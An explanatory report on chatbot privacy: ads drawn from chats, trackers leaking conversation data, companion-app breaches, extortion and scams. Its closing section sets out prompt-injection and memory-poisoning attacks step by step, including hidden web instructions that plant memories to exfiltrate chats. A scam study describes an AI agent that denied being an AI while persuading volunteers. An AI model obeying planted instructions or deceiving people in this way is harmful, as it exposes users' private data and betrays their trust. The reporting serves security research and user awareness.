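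Meta said it was introducing the change in "most regions". The first rollout skipped the European Union, among other places, according to Particle.news' *Meta to Use Meta AI Chat Conversations to Personalize Feeds and Ads*. Chats with Meta AI on WhatsApp don't affect a person's Facebook or Instagram unless they have linked the accounts in Meta's Accounts Center. In EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), 36 organisations asked the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to investigate and suspend the practice.

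### OpenAI's rules

ChatGPT began showing ads to adults in the United States on 9 February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By 11 August the ads had reached Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. On 21 August, Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026) reported that they would launch across Europe the following week. By late October the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

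The ads appear below ChatGPT's replies on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company always uses the current conversation to choose them. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads. Users can switch personalisation off, and personalised ads were not available at first in the EU, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Switzerland. To avoid ads, people can pay for the Plus plan, accept lower limits on the Free plan, or use Temporary Chats.

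When several ads are eligible, advertisers compete in a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction", according to OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*. In a standard auction of this kind, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. If a meal-kit company bids $5 per click with a relevance of 0.4 and a pottery studio bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8, their scores are 2.0 and 2.4, so the studio wins and pays 2.0 ÷ 0.8 = $2.50 for a click. OpenAI's exact formula may differ, but weighting bids by relevance gives it a financial reason to understand its users well, because people are more likely to click on ads that suit them.

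OpenAI says advertisers never receive users' chats, memories, names, email addresses or IP addresses. They get totals, such as how many people saw an ad, clicked on it or then bought something. But a click can reveal something about the person who clicked. Advertisers can supply "context hints", which describe the conversations where their products might be relevant, and can add tracking codes to their links. A furniture shop could write one ad for people setting up home alone and give it a unique code. Anyone who arrived with that code would probably have been discussing something similar, and if they bought a bed, the shop would also have their name and address. The shop could be wrong about them, because the hints only guide how ads are matched to conversations. OpenAI also says it has guardrails against narrow targeting.

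### Sensitive topics and minors

OpenAI's stated policies treat emotional conversations more cautiously than Meta's do. OpenAI's *Ad policies*, updated on 20 November 2026, prohibit ads in conversations that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. They also prohibit ads in conversations about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend, and in those that reveal a real person's vulnerability, such as grief, loneliness or relationship distress. But a passing mention of such a problem does not necessarily prevent ads from appearing.

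OpenAI has already loosened its rules on ads once. In February, it said that ads would not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics." In April, it stopped blocking ads by default when people ask for medical, legal or financial advice, though it still keeps them out of sensitive conversations. An ad could therefore appear with a general question about how a blood-pressure drug works, but should not appear with one about the user's own heart failure.

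OpenAI also restricts what companies can advertise. It bans political ads and ads for gambling and dating apps. It accepts some health and financial advertisers after approving them, mostly in the United States.

OpenAI doesn't show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. It relies on the age users give and on a model that predicts their age from their habits, including when they use ChatGPT and the general topics they discuss. Some teenagers will presumably pass as adults. Visitors who haven't logged in have no account to check, but OpenAI says the ads they see are appropriate for all audiences.

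### From a lonely message to an ad

Suppose a user writes, "I moved here in March and I still haven't made a single friend. I feel so lonely." Under the published rules, the message could lead to an ad as follows:

1. The user sends the message. OpenAI says the process stops here for ads in this conversation, because loneliness is the main subject. If the user had asked for a good pub quiz and only mentioned feeling a bit lonely, an ad might still appear. Meta's stated exclusions would stop the process only if the company treated the message as being about health or another protected topic.
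2. The system stores something. Meta could record an interest in meeting people, much as it records one in hiking. ChatGPT could save a memory that the user has recently moved and has no friends nearby.
3. A week later, the user scrolls through Instagram or asks ChatGPT for ideas for Saturday. Meta can combine the recorded interest with the user's likes and follows. ChatGPT can draw on the memory if personalised ads are on. If they are off, OpenAI says that it uses only the current chat and basic context such as location.
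4. The company picks an ad, perhaps for a pottery class. OpenAI's ban on dating ads removes one obvious type of advertiser.
5. The user clicks. According to OpenAI, the studio never receives the message about loneliness, though the tracking code in the link may show which ad brought the visitor.

The third step is the weak point in OpenAI's protection. The rules apply to the conversation in which an ad appears, such as a harmless chat about Saturday plans. OpenAI doesn't promise, on its help page or in its ad policies, that it won't use memories from a conversation about feeling lonely to help choose that ad.

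An ad for a pottery class might be exactly what this user needs. The same process could show the user an ad for an overpriced course in making friends, whose seller would benefit from the user's loneliness without knowing about it.

### How outside companies receive parts of chats

Users can learn little from either company's advertising rules about trackers, which are pieces of code from outside companies that many websites load to measure visits or advertise. When a page opens, a tracker can send the page's address and title to the tracker's owner, along with a cookie that identifies the browser. On a news site, this reveals which article someone is reading. A chatbot's page title is often a summary of the conversation, so the tracker's owner can learn what the user discussed. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of trackers on chatbot websites, concluded that many leaks happen unintentionally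 in this way.

In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues examined nine services: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, DeepSeek, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI and the French company Mistral's Le Chat. Most of the team work at IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid. They ran their tests in Spain in May 2026 and finished the manuscript that September.

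The researchers acted as users asking about a medical condition and recorded the data their browser and an Android phone sent. Rijo (2026) explains in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* that they repeated the conversations, varying whether they ignored, refused or accepted cookies, whether they used a guest, free or paid account, and whether they shared the chat. They tested each combination only once because pilot runs had given the same result every time.

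All nine services contacted at least one advertising or tracking company, and the team counted 44 outside organisations in total. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps passed on something from the conversation itself. The table shows the main leaks, as described in Cornelißen's *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* (2026), Zahn's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok*, and MacSouverain's *Ton IA parle aux régies pub, coupe son micro* (2026).

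| Chatbot | What left the service | Where it went |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | Chat link and title; from shared chats, also the latest prompt and a screenshot | Meta and TikTok, among others |
| Perplexity | Chat link and email address (website); typed prompts (Android app, guest users) | Datadog (website); Wingify (app) |
| Claude | Chat identifier; chat link and email address | Datadog; Intercom |
| Le Chat | Chat link, title and email address | Intercom |
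| ChatGPT | Chat identifier | Datadog |

Google's Gemini, the sixth website, also passed on chat titles. But the team counted Google's own advertising and analytics services as outside companies even when they appeared in Gemini, so some of the data Gemini passed on may have stayed within Google.

Datadog monitors how well software runs, Intercom provides customer-support tools, and Wingify tests different versions of apps and websites. These companies supply services to the chatbot providers, and sending them data is less alarming than sending it to an advertising network. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's promise to keep chats from advertisers, for example. But it means more companies hold data that could point to a private conversation.

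Grok's leaks were the most serious. Grok titled one test conversation "Early Parkinson's Disease Symptoms", which reveals the subject to anyone who receives the title. When a visitor opened a shared Grok chat and accepted cookies, TikTok received a picture of the conversation. The person who had written the chat had no say in the visitor's choice. In the published example, the chat was about a biopsy result.

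### Linking a chat to a person

The leaked titles and links were often sent with persistent identifiers, such as advertising cookies, the advertising ID of an Android phone or a hashed email address. A hash is a string calculated from the address, and the same address always gives the same string. It is hard to reverse, but a company can hash the addresses it already holds and look for a match. Meta or TikTok could therefore connect a chat title to an existing customer. Meta's promise about health topics concerns conversations with Meta AI, so it doesn't obviously cover a title sent from Grok.

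Refusing cookies helps only partly, leaving 80.8% of the outside services active, according to Rijo. On Grok's website, refusing cookies stopped all of this tracking of a user's own chats. On Claude's, it stopped a system that forwarded users' actions to 11 advertising platforms through Anthropic's own server, where ad blockers can't detect it. But Intercom still received the chat link and email address, because Anthropic treats Intercom's cookies as necessary. Paying for a subscription made no clear difference to the tracking.

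A leaked link can also reveal more than a chat's title. Grok's chats were open by default to anyone with the link. The researchers put web addresses in some of them to see whether anyone would visit, and recorded 70 visits from 14 countries over the following hours and days. People or automated systems were evidently finding the addresses, but the visits don't show that Meta or TikTok was reading the chats, and the researchers say they have no evidence that the companies receiving the data read any conversations.

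The team had published early results on ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity in May. A critical response, ndurner's *LeakyLM*, argued that the framing overstated the evidence. Only Grok and some Perplexity settings had sent trackers a link that could open the conversation, while the evidence on ChatGPT and Claude concerned titles, links, identifiers and similar data. A link plus an email address is still enough to show who had a conversation and when.

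The researchers informed xAI, which makes Grok, on 17 April 2026 and had received no answer by the time of their September manuscript. Grok's chat links were still public on 10 September. Perplexity stopped sending chat links to Meta on 3 April, possibly because of a class action in the United States. OpenAI added a notice about outside trackers to its privacy policy on 15 August, but the researchers don't know whether their work prompted it.

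The study shows that fragments of sensitive chats reach companies that sell advertising, but it found no ads targeted using those fragments. The test conversations were about health, and none of the nine services is a dedicated companion app.

### Do ads belong in a companion's conversations?

*The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) argues that companion chatbots differ from search engines as a place for ads because people talk to them expecting intimacy, trust and validation. Promotion inside such a conversation can pass for ordinary friendliness. Someone who searches for running shoes sees competing links and knows that the shops want their money. If a companion chatbot that has comforted them through a divorce suggests taking up running and names a brand, they have less reason to suspect an ad.

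Knowing that the companion is a machine may not protect users. Figueroa recalls that Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was asked by his secretary to leave the room while she talked to it, although she knew it was a program. The economic harm from a single ad may be trivial, but Figueroa argues that the harm becomes large across millions of conversations and that the ads would also damage the conversations themselves. He wants to ban undisclosed promotion in these conversations, and Utah already limits advertising by mental health chatbots.

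OpenAI defends the ads by arguing that they pay for free access and can be kept separate from ChatGPT's answers. The Free and Go plans cost a lot to run, and many users could not or would not pay for a more expensive plan. The company says that the ads run on separate systems from the chat model, are clearly labelled and don't influence what ChatGPT writes. By default, ChatGPT can't see the ads. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed them. It gave no figures, and users may also leave an ad alone because they haven't noticed it.

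In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people used a chatbot with no ads, with labelled ads or with unlabelled ads woven into its replies. Participants had trouble spotting the ads and rated the replies with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive. The study was small and did not use a companion chatbot, but it supports both Figueroa's concern about hidden promotion and OpenAI's decision to keep ads out of the answers.

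Even when ads are clearly labelled and kept separate from the chatbot's answers, the provider can choose them based on something the user confided weeks earlier. Ads also give the provider more reason to prolong conversations. OpenAI says it doesn't optimise for time spent, but outsiders can't easily check this.

The people who confide most in chatbots may also find ads hardest to avoid. Users on ChatGPT's Free plan can turn off ads if they accept a lower message limit. That limit hardly matters to someone who asks for a recipe once a week, but someone who talks to the chatbot every night because they have nobody else would have to pay, talk less or accept the ads.

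## Leaks of companion chats and what thieves can do with them

A tracker usually receives only a chat's title or link, but an unprotected server can expose whole conversations to anyone who finds it. In 2025, researchers at the security news site Cybernews found such a server behind Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, two companion apps from Hong Kong-based Imagime Interactive Limited. It exposed 43 million messages and more than 600,000 images and videos from over 400,000 people, according to Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* (2025). That is about 107 messages per person. The researchers said almost none of the content was safe for work.

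### The open server at Chattee and GiMe

The server ran Apache Kafka, widely used software that passes data between the parts of an online service. When someone wrote to a companion, the message went through Kafka to the program running the chatbot, and the reply came back the same way. Kafka can keep messages for a while after delivering them, so an outsider who connects may see old conversations as well as new ones.

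A company can set Kafka to require a password or certificate from every program that connects. Imagime had not done this, so anyone who knew the server's address could read what passed through it. According to Malwarebytes, the fix mostly involves changing settings and costs little. Purchase records on the server suggested that the apps had earned more than $1 million.

The data contained no names or email addresses, but it did include IP addresses and device identifiers. Heise's *Intimate conversations with AI chatbots were visible to everyone* explains that these can often reveal who someone is when combined with earlier leaks. If a shop had leaked its customers' names along with the same identifiers, a thief could look for matches. A match on an IP address might be wrong, because households share them, but a device identifier normally belongs to one phone. Users who had sent their companion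 a photo of their face were even easier to identify.

The server also exposed authentication tokens, the codes that show a user has already logged in. A thief could have used them to take over accounts, according to Daily Security Review's *AI Companion Apps Expose Millions of Intimate Messages after Unprotected Kafka Instances*. The purchase records showed that one user had spent $18,000 on in-app currency. A thief could have used these records to sort users by spending and start with those with the most money and, probably, the strongest attachment.

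It isn't clear when the server first became accessible. Daily Security Review dates the discovery to 29 August 2025, while Fox News gives 28 August. The researchers first reported the problem on 5 September and alerted incident response teams on 15 September, and the leak ended on 19 September. The chats were accessible for at least three weeks, including the two weeks after the first report.

There is no public evidence that anyone besides the researchers took the data. But BetaNews' *AI girlfriend apps leaked millions of intimate conversations and images* reports that search engines for internet-connected devices had already listed the server, so finding it required little skill. Imagime's connection records, if the company kept any, might show whether anyone else read the messages.

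### Exposed chats and stolen chats

A database is exposed if outsiders could have copied it, and stolen if somebody did so for their own purposes. Theft is known to have happened in only two of the five cases below.

| Service | Data | Exposure or proven theft |
|---|---|---|
| Muah.AI, 2024 | 1.9 million email addresses, with prompts | Theft |
| Chattee and GiMe, 2025 | 43 million messages from over 400,000 users | Exposure |
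| Chat & Ask AI, January 2026 | About 300 million messages from 25 million users | Exposure; a researcher copied a sample |
| MyLovely.ai, April 2026 | About 106,000 accounts, with prompts | Theft; data posted on a criminal forum |
| 302.ai, October 2026 | More than 144,000 chat logs | Exposure |

Chat & Ask AI is a general chatbot app that passes messages to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, a researcher who goes by Harry found that outsiders could easily register as authorised users of the app's database. He extracted about a million messages from 60,000 users to analyse. Some users had asked how to kill themselves painlessly. The files also contained the name each user had given the chatbot, which would help a scammer impersonate it.

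Harry alerted the app's developer, Codeway, on 20 January 2026, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*. Codeway fixed the problem within hours. Harry found the same kind of mistake in 103 of the 200 iPhone apps he scanned, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026). The size of the leak is less certain. Hackread and Malwarebytes put it at 300 million messages, while OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026) gives 406 million records from 18 million users.

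The company 302.ai, which also connects customers to other companies' models, left 17.6 million files in a publicly accessible folder on Microsoft's cloud, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). Some of the chat logs in the folder contained home addresses and dates of birth that people had probably typed in themselves. Others came from the customer-support chatbot of a sex doll manufacturer, whose customers may never have heard of 302.ai. Cybernews, which found this leak too, saw no evidence that criminals had accessed the files.

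The MyLovely.ai leak is much smaller but more dangerous for the people in it, because criminals have the data and could identify them. MyLovely.ai offers "AI girlfriends" and generates sexual images. Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users* (2026) describes a database, posted on a dark web forum, that contained email addresses and 113,000 explicit prompts, nearly 70,000 of them tied to individual accounts.

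### An audit of 17 companion apps

In March 2026, the mobile security company Oversecured published an audit of 17 Android companion apps with more than 150 million combined installations. Ten had flaws that could expose users' conversations, and the flaws were critical in six of them, according to Biometric Update's *Aura breach and AI companion app flaws sharpen privacy fears*.

Some of these paths depended on other conditions. Anyone who downloaded one app could extract a private key to the developer's Google Cloud account from its code. If the developer had stored chats in the same cloud project, the key could have opened every user's history. But Oversecured's *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026) says the key led to an invoicing project, and doesn't report finding any chats there.

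Another flaw let a malicious app on the same phone insert its own code into the companion's chat window, then read the conversation and add fake messages. An attacker would have to get the app onto each victim's phone, but could then speak to the victim as their companion, which normally only the provider can do.

Oversecured found ways to break in but didn't show that anyone had used them. It sells security scans, so alarming results are good for its business. It withheld the apps' names because the flaws remained unfixed, so outsiders can't easily check its findings. Still, the leaks at Chattee and Chat & Ask AI show that mistakes this basic do occur in popular apps.

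### Is there any proven extortion?

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of someone being blackmailed with their companion chats. The closest case is from 2024, when a hacker stole the database of Muah.AI, a site for uncensored sexual conversations with chatbots, as 404 Media's *Hacked ‘AI Girlfriend’ Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse* first reported. According to *Muah.AI Data Breach*, by the breach-tracking service Have I Been Pwned, the stolen data included 1.9 million email addresses alongside prompts for images, many of them sexual and some describing child abuse. Many of the addresses appeared to contain users' real names.

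Reports of extortion followed within days. In an update of 11 October, Malwarebytes' *AI girlfriend site breached, user fantasies stolen* (2024) mentioned active extortion attempts but said it was not yet known whether they used people's activity on the site or only their leaked email addresses. Deccan Herald attributed the extortion claim to a social media post. *The muah.ai data breach*, by the law firm Linklaters, mentions unsourced reports that criminals had asked IT employees for access to their employers' systems. All of these accounts could come from the same post.

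The disclosures themselves were more useful to the extortionists if they had read the prompts. Someone with only a list of addresses can send every user the same threat and rely on their embarrassment at having used the site, while someone who also has the prompts can quote each user's own words. A language model could cheaply write a separate threat to each user, and even lines from a role-play could be used in one.

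Blackmailers have used other stolen secrets on a large scale. After the 2015 breach of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, some users received demands for $2,500 in bitcoin, according to Linklaters. In Finland, hackers stole session notes on 33,000 patients of the psychotherapy clinic Vastaamo and demanded ransoms from the patients individually, according to Oversecured's *Security researchers find vulnerabilities in mental health apps*. Companion chats can contain much the same confessions as therapy notes, so they may be just as useful to criminals.

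Victims also have good reason to stay silent. 404 Media tried to contact dozens of people in the Muah.AI data for comment, and none responded. So some extortion has probably gone unreported. But extortion using stolen chats may still be rare, since criminals can bluff by sending threats to random addresses without stealing any chats.

### AI agents and romance scams

A thief could also use a chat log to gain someone's trust. In a romance-baiting scam, criminals pose as a friend or lover for weeks and then steer the victim towards a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 145 people who had worked in or around such operations, many of them victims of trafficking. In one group of about 300 in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did nothing but find targets and build trust with them.

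These workers had to learn a target's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations. The operations pursued people who had money and seemed easy to manipulate, such as lonely people, and dropped the rest. A companion chat log could give a scammer much of this information before the first message. The Chattee data would have been especially useful because it combined intimate conversations with spending records. But the researchers don't report any operation using leaked chats.

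All 34 scam insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate or polish messages or to draft replies based on a victim's earlier ones. The researchers heard of no scam that AI ran from start to finish. The insiders said this was mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI.

To see whether AI could build trust by itself, Gressel and colleagues told volunteers that they would text with two people for a week, but one was an AI agent based mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both partners followed a daily plan adapted from scammers' playbooks, with the romance removed. Software broke the AI's replies into short messages, added typing errors and delayed sending them. The agent also received summaries of earlier days, so it could ask about things the volunteer had mentioned. On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to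 install a harmless app that stood in for a fake investment platform.

The 22 people who finished the study trusted the AI more than the human overall (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004), while ratings of reliability did not differ significantly. The AI persuaded 46% (about ten people) to install its app, and the human persuaded 18% (about four). With so few people, even this gap could be due to chance. It would be significant at the 5% level on a standard exact test for paired answers only if everyone who installed the human's app had also installed the AI's.

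The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not scammers, and they sent the messages as part of their regular work. Real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their quotas. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans recommended a puzzle app, so some volunteers may simply have preferred one app to the other.

Volunteers sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI, which makes the comparison less even. But this imbalance reflects a real advantage, since an AI agent can give every victim its full attention at once. One volunteer asked whether the partner was using AI to answer, but believed the denial. After learning the truth, the volunteer wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

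The experiment suggests that AI can win a stranger's trust within a week, although installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. Neither partner had any stolen conversations to work from, so the experiment can't show whether a leaked log would make winning trust easier. Personal details added little to political persuasion in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. But a scammer also has to choose victims, and a log could help with that even if it made the messages no more convincing.

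### What would have limited the damage

Access controls would have prevented the Chattee leak. Some companies will keep getting such settings wrong, so how much an intruder can read after getting in also matters.

Deleting chats quickly leaves less to steal at any one time. Cybernews found an open server belonging to Vyro AI, the company behind the chatbots Chatly and Chatbotx, that held only about two to seven days of logs, according to Daily Security Review's *Popular AI Chatbots Leak Sensitive User Data from Unsecured Server*. But Today's General Counsel's *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server* reports that search engines had listed the server as early as February, and it may have been open for months. A thief who returned every few days could have collected far more than a week of chats.

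Conversations in ChatGPT's Temporary Chat don't appear in the user's history or create memories, though OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety reasons. The user can't reopen the chat later, which hardly matters for a question about a rash, but few people would want a companion that forgot each conversation. A court can also override a deletion policy. In 2025, the court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, and the order remained in force for several months.

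Encryption scrambles text so that only someone with the right key can read it, so how much it helps depends on who holds the key. Muah.AI advertised "encrypted communication", which usually means protecting messages on their way to the server. That did not stop a thief who had reached the database. An older Mozilla Foundation review of romantic chatbots found that 64% had not published clear information about whether they used encryption.

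Lumo, a chatbot from the Swiss company Proton, encrypts saved chats with keys that only the user can unlock. A thief who copied the database would get unreadable text, and so would a company that bought it. But unlike OpenAI, Proton can't build up a memory from saved chats in the background, and a user who loses both their password and their recovery details loses their chats. At its launch in 2025, Lumo also used freely downloadable models that were less capable than the leading commercial ones.

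Encrypting saved chats wouldn't have been enough at Chattee, because the open server carried messages on their way to the model. Confer, a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, who co-founded the messaging app Signal, is designed so that even the provider can't read messages while processing them:

1. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a server whose memory the processor keeps encrypted.
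2. The processor signs a digital fingerprint of the software running there, and the user's device checks that it matches the published version.
3. The device encrypts the message so that only the sealed environment can unlock it.
4. The model reads the message inside the environment and sends back an encrypted reply.

With this design, someone connecting to Chattee's server would have found scrambled messages, although IP addresses and purchase records could still have leaked.

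In early 2026, Confer limited free users to 20 messages a day and charged $35 a month for unlimited use. A provider that can't read conversations also can't review them for abuse or for signs that a user is in danger, although the model can still respond to what the user writes. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted secrets from several processors of the kind used for this sealed hardware. Encryption on the server also can't stop a malicious app from reading the chat on the user's phone, or an attacker from planting false instructions in the chatbot's memory.

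## Attacks on the memory of chatbots

An attacker can sometimes learn what people have told a chatbot without breaking into a server. Many chatbots can open web pages, files and emails, and the model receives their contents in the same context window as the user's message. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in this content, and the model follows them as if the user had written them.

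If a chatbot has no memory feature, the effect of the hidden instructions normally ends with the conversation. A memory feature lets the instructions make the chatbot save a false note, which then enters later chats. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji of the company Conscia explains that the note may take effect weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with. By then the user may have forgotten the page the note came from.

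Attackers can steal the facts stored in a chatbot's memory. They can also insert false ones, which security researchers call memory poisoning. Some attacks do both by planting an instruction in memory that makes the chatbot send the attacker whatever the user types.

### The 2024 attack on ChatGPT

Security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this combination on the ChatGPT app for Mac computers. He describes it on his blog, in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*:

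1. The user asked ChatGPT to look at a web page or document that contained hidden instructions.
2. ChatGPT saved a memory telling it to load an image from the attacker's server whenever it replied.
3. In every later chat, the request for the image carried the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to that server. The image could be invisible.

OpenAI had known about part of the problem since at least April 2023, when Rehberger reported the image trick. That December, OpenAI began checking web addresses before displaying them, but at first only on ChatGPT's website. In May 2024, Rehberger reported that a web page could plant false memories. OpenAI closed that report as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. He sent a full demonstration in June, and OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September.

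The fix blocked the route the attack used to steal conversations from the app, but web pages could still plant memories and so influence ChatGPT's answers.

### Later thefts from memory

OpenAI also tried to keep web pages away from users' memories. ChatGPT used a second model, SearchGPT, to open pages, and SearchGPT couldn't see the memories. In November 2025, Tenable's *HackedGPT* described seven weaknesses and attack techniques, including a way around this separation. Instructions hidden in a blog comment made SearchGPT add further instructions to its summary. ChatGPT then read the summary as part of the conversation and followed those instructions. They could make it save a memory that caused it to leak private information with every later reply.

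OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses. Several still worked with GPT-5, although Tenable demonstrated the memory attack on the older GPT-4o.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes another way around OpenAI's protections. ChatGPT could not use its memory in a chat after it had used a connected app such as Gmail, but it could read its memory first and then open Gmail. A malicious file could therefore plant a rule in ChatGPT's memory to check for an email from the attacker before answering any message. The email contained the instructions for stealing data. A second planted rule was to save any sensitive information the user shared, which would give the attacker more to steal over time.

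Radware also altered a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give misleading medical advice. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December 2025, 81 days after Radware reported it.

An attacker can also steal memories without planting any. In *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026), Claude sent its user's name, employer and home town to an outside server during a conversation that looked normal. Claude could read a daily summary of recent chats, search the full history and browse the web. According to Paul, the memory system was secure by itself, but combining it with browsing made the leak possible. A month later, Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) reported that hidden instructions had extracted full Grok chat histories without the user clicking on anything.

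Even a short list of memories can be worth stealing. Dash and colleagues found fears and beliefs in about half of ChatGPT's memory entries, and personal data as European law defines it in 28%. But these attacks were demonstrations, and Rehberger, Tenable and Radware don't report that criminals had used them. Tenable, Radware and Adversa AI, like Oversecured, also have security products to sell.

### Companies that plant recommendations

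Businesses have tried to write to people's chatbot memories. Microsoft (2026) found that some websites' "Summarize with AI" buttons opened the visitor's own AI assistant with a prefilled request, which asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Visitors could see this by inspecting the link, but few people read a long web address before clicking a button.

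In a 60-day period, Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services, and one sold security products. In some prompts, the companies only asked the assistant to treat a website as an authority. In the most aggressive ones, they tried to store whole passages of marketing copy in its memory.

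Companies don't need much skill to do this. The free software package CiteMET provides ready-made buttons, and there are website plugins too. According to marketing quoted by Microsoft, such tools help websites "build presence in AI memory".

The 50 prompts were attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or whether people changed what they bought. The prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft's examples of serious harm, such as a business that collapses after biased advice about cryptocurrency, are hypothetical. However, a count based on email would miss buttons that appeared only on websites.

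Microsoft says it has added protections to its assistant, Copilot, and that several tricks reported earlier no longer worked. It filters out known attack patterns, separates users' instructions from outside content, and lets users view and delete saved memories. The separation may help little against these buttons, because they put the planted request in the box where users type their own.

By planting a recommendation in a chatbot's memory, a company can influence private conversations, which outsiders normally can't do. In a hypothetical case, a user has told an assistant about their insomnia and panic attacks for months. They once clicked a summary button on a supplement shop's blog, which planted a note in the assistant's memory that the shop is an expert source. When the user asks what might help them sleep, the assistant has both their history and the note, so the shop can profit from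 the disclosures without seeing them.

Such a recommendation would look like the assistant's own advice. OpenAI labels its ads and says it keeps them out of conversations about loneliness or grief, but these rules don't apply to a note planted by an outsider. Search Engine Journal points out that planted memories also bypass AI search's comparison of what different websites say about a business. Users who don't know about the note can't discount the recommendation as they might an ad. This comes close to manipulation, since it exploits their trust in an adviser that seems neutral.

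### How often false memories work

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each step of such an attack on six models. Each of their 700 test cases paired a document, such as a news article or legal filing, with a false memory to plant. An AI system repeatedly revised the hidden text until it worked across many documents and goals. The attacker never had access to the user's memories and took no part in the later conversation.

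For the attack to succeed, the chatbot had to save the memory, retrieve it in a new conversation and let it affect the answer. The table covers the 500 cases that targeted preferences, beliefs or conversational behaviour. The "used" column gives the share of related conversations in which the memory affected the answer once the chatbot had retrieved it. The last two columns show how often the chatbot saved the memory when its instructions contained a defence.

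| Model | Saved | Used | Saved despite defence | Saved when the attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 42% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 54% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 69% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 83% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78% | 6.2% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 85% | 0.4% | 25.2% |

When the later conversation was on a related topic, the system retrieved between 90% and 95% of the false memories. For GPT-5.5, multiplying the three rates gives a rough overall success rate:

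0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 = 0.496, or about 50%

The researchers' own combined estimates ranged from 41% to 74%. These rates assume that the user has already given the chatbot the malicious document, so they don't measure how often people would come across one.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried attacks on the ordinary web versions of three chatbots, with 25 cases for each. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi did in 22. The researchers had picked attacks that had already succeeded in the main tests, so the results confirm that the problem exists in real products but don't measure how often attacks would succeed.

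Planted memories can also carry political opinions. Seo, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MEMORY Wins All*, posted comments on a simulated social network, where an AI agent summarised popular discussions for its user. The comments contained opinions but no instructions. An add-on written by the attacker picked out these comments and saved them to the agent's memory. In one test, an agent that had answered neutrally about a political topic began to lean towards the planted view.

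Across seven models, the agent's answers matched the attacker's view at least 91% of the time in two of the four tasks. But the user must first install the attacker's add-on, and the team measured only those answers. Nobody has shown that such answers change a user's vote.

### When the attacks fail

A false memory has little effect on conversations about other subjects. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, the system retrieved only 3% to 8% of the planted preferences and beliefs when the topic was unrelated, and the overall success rate was at most 1%. An attacker who wants to exploit someone's grief therefore has to plant a memory about grief.

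Genuine memories can also make an attack less likely to succeed. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) attacked a medical-records assistant whose users all shared one memory. They tried to make it confuse one patient's records with another's. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62% of the time when the memory was empty, but less than 7% of the time when it already held six genuine entries, two of them about the same patient.

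One reason is that this assistant retrieved only the three most similar entries, so genuine entries could keep the false one from being retrieved. ChatGPT's older saved-memory system put every entry in the context window, which would remove that protection. The experiment also used small, older models and a single pair of patients.

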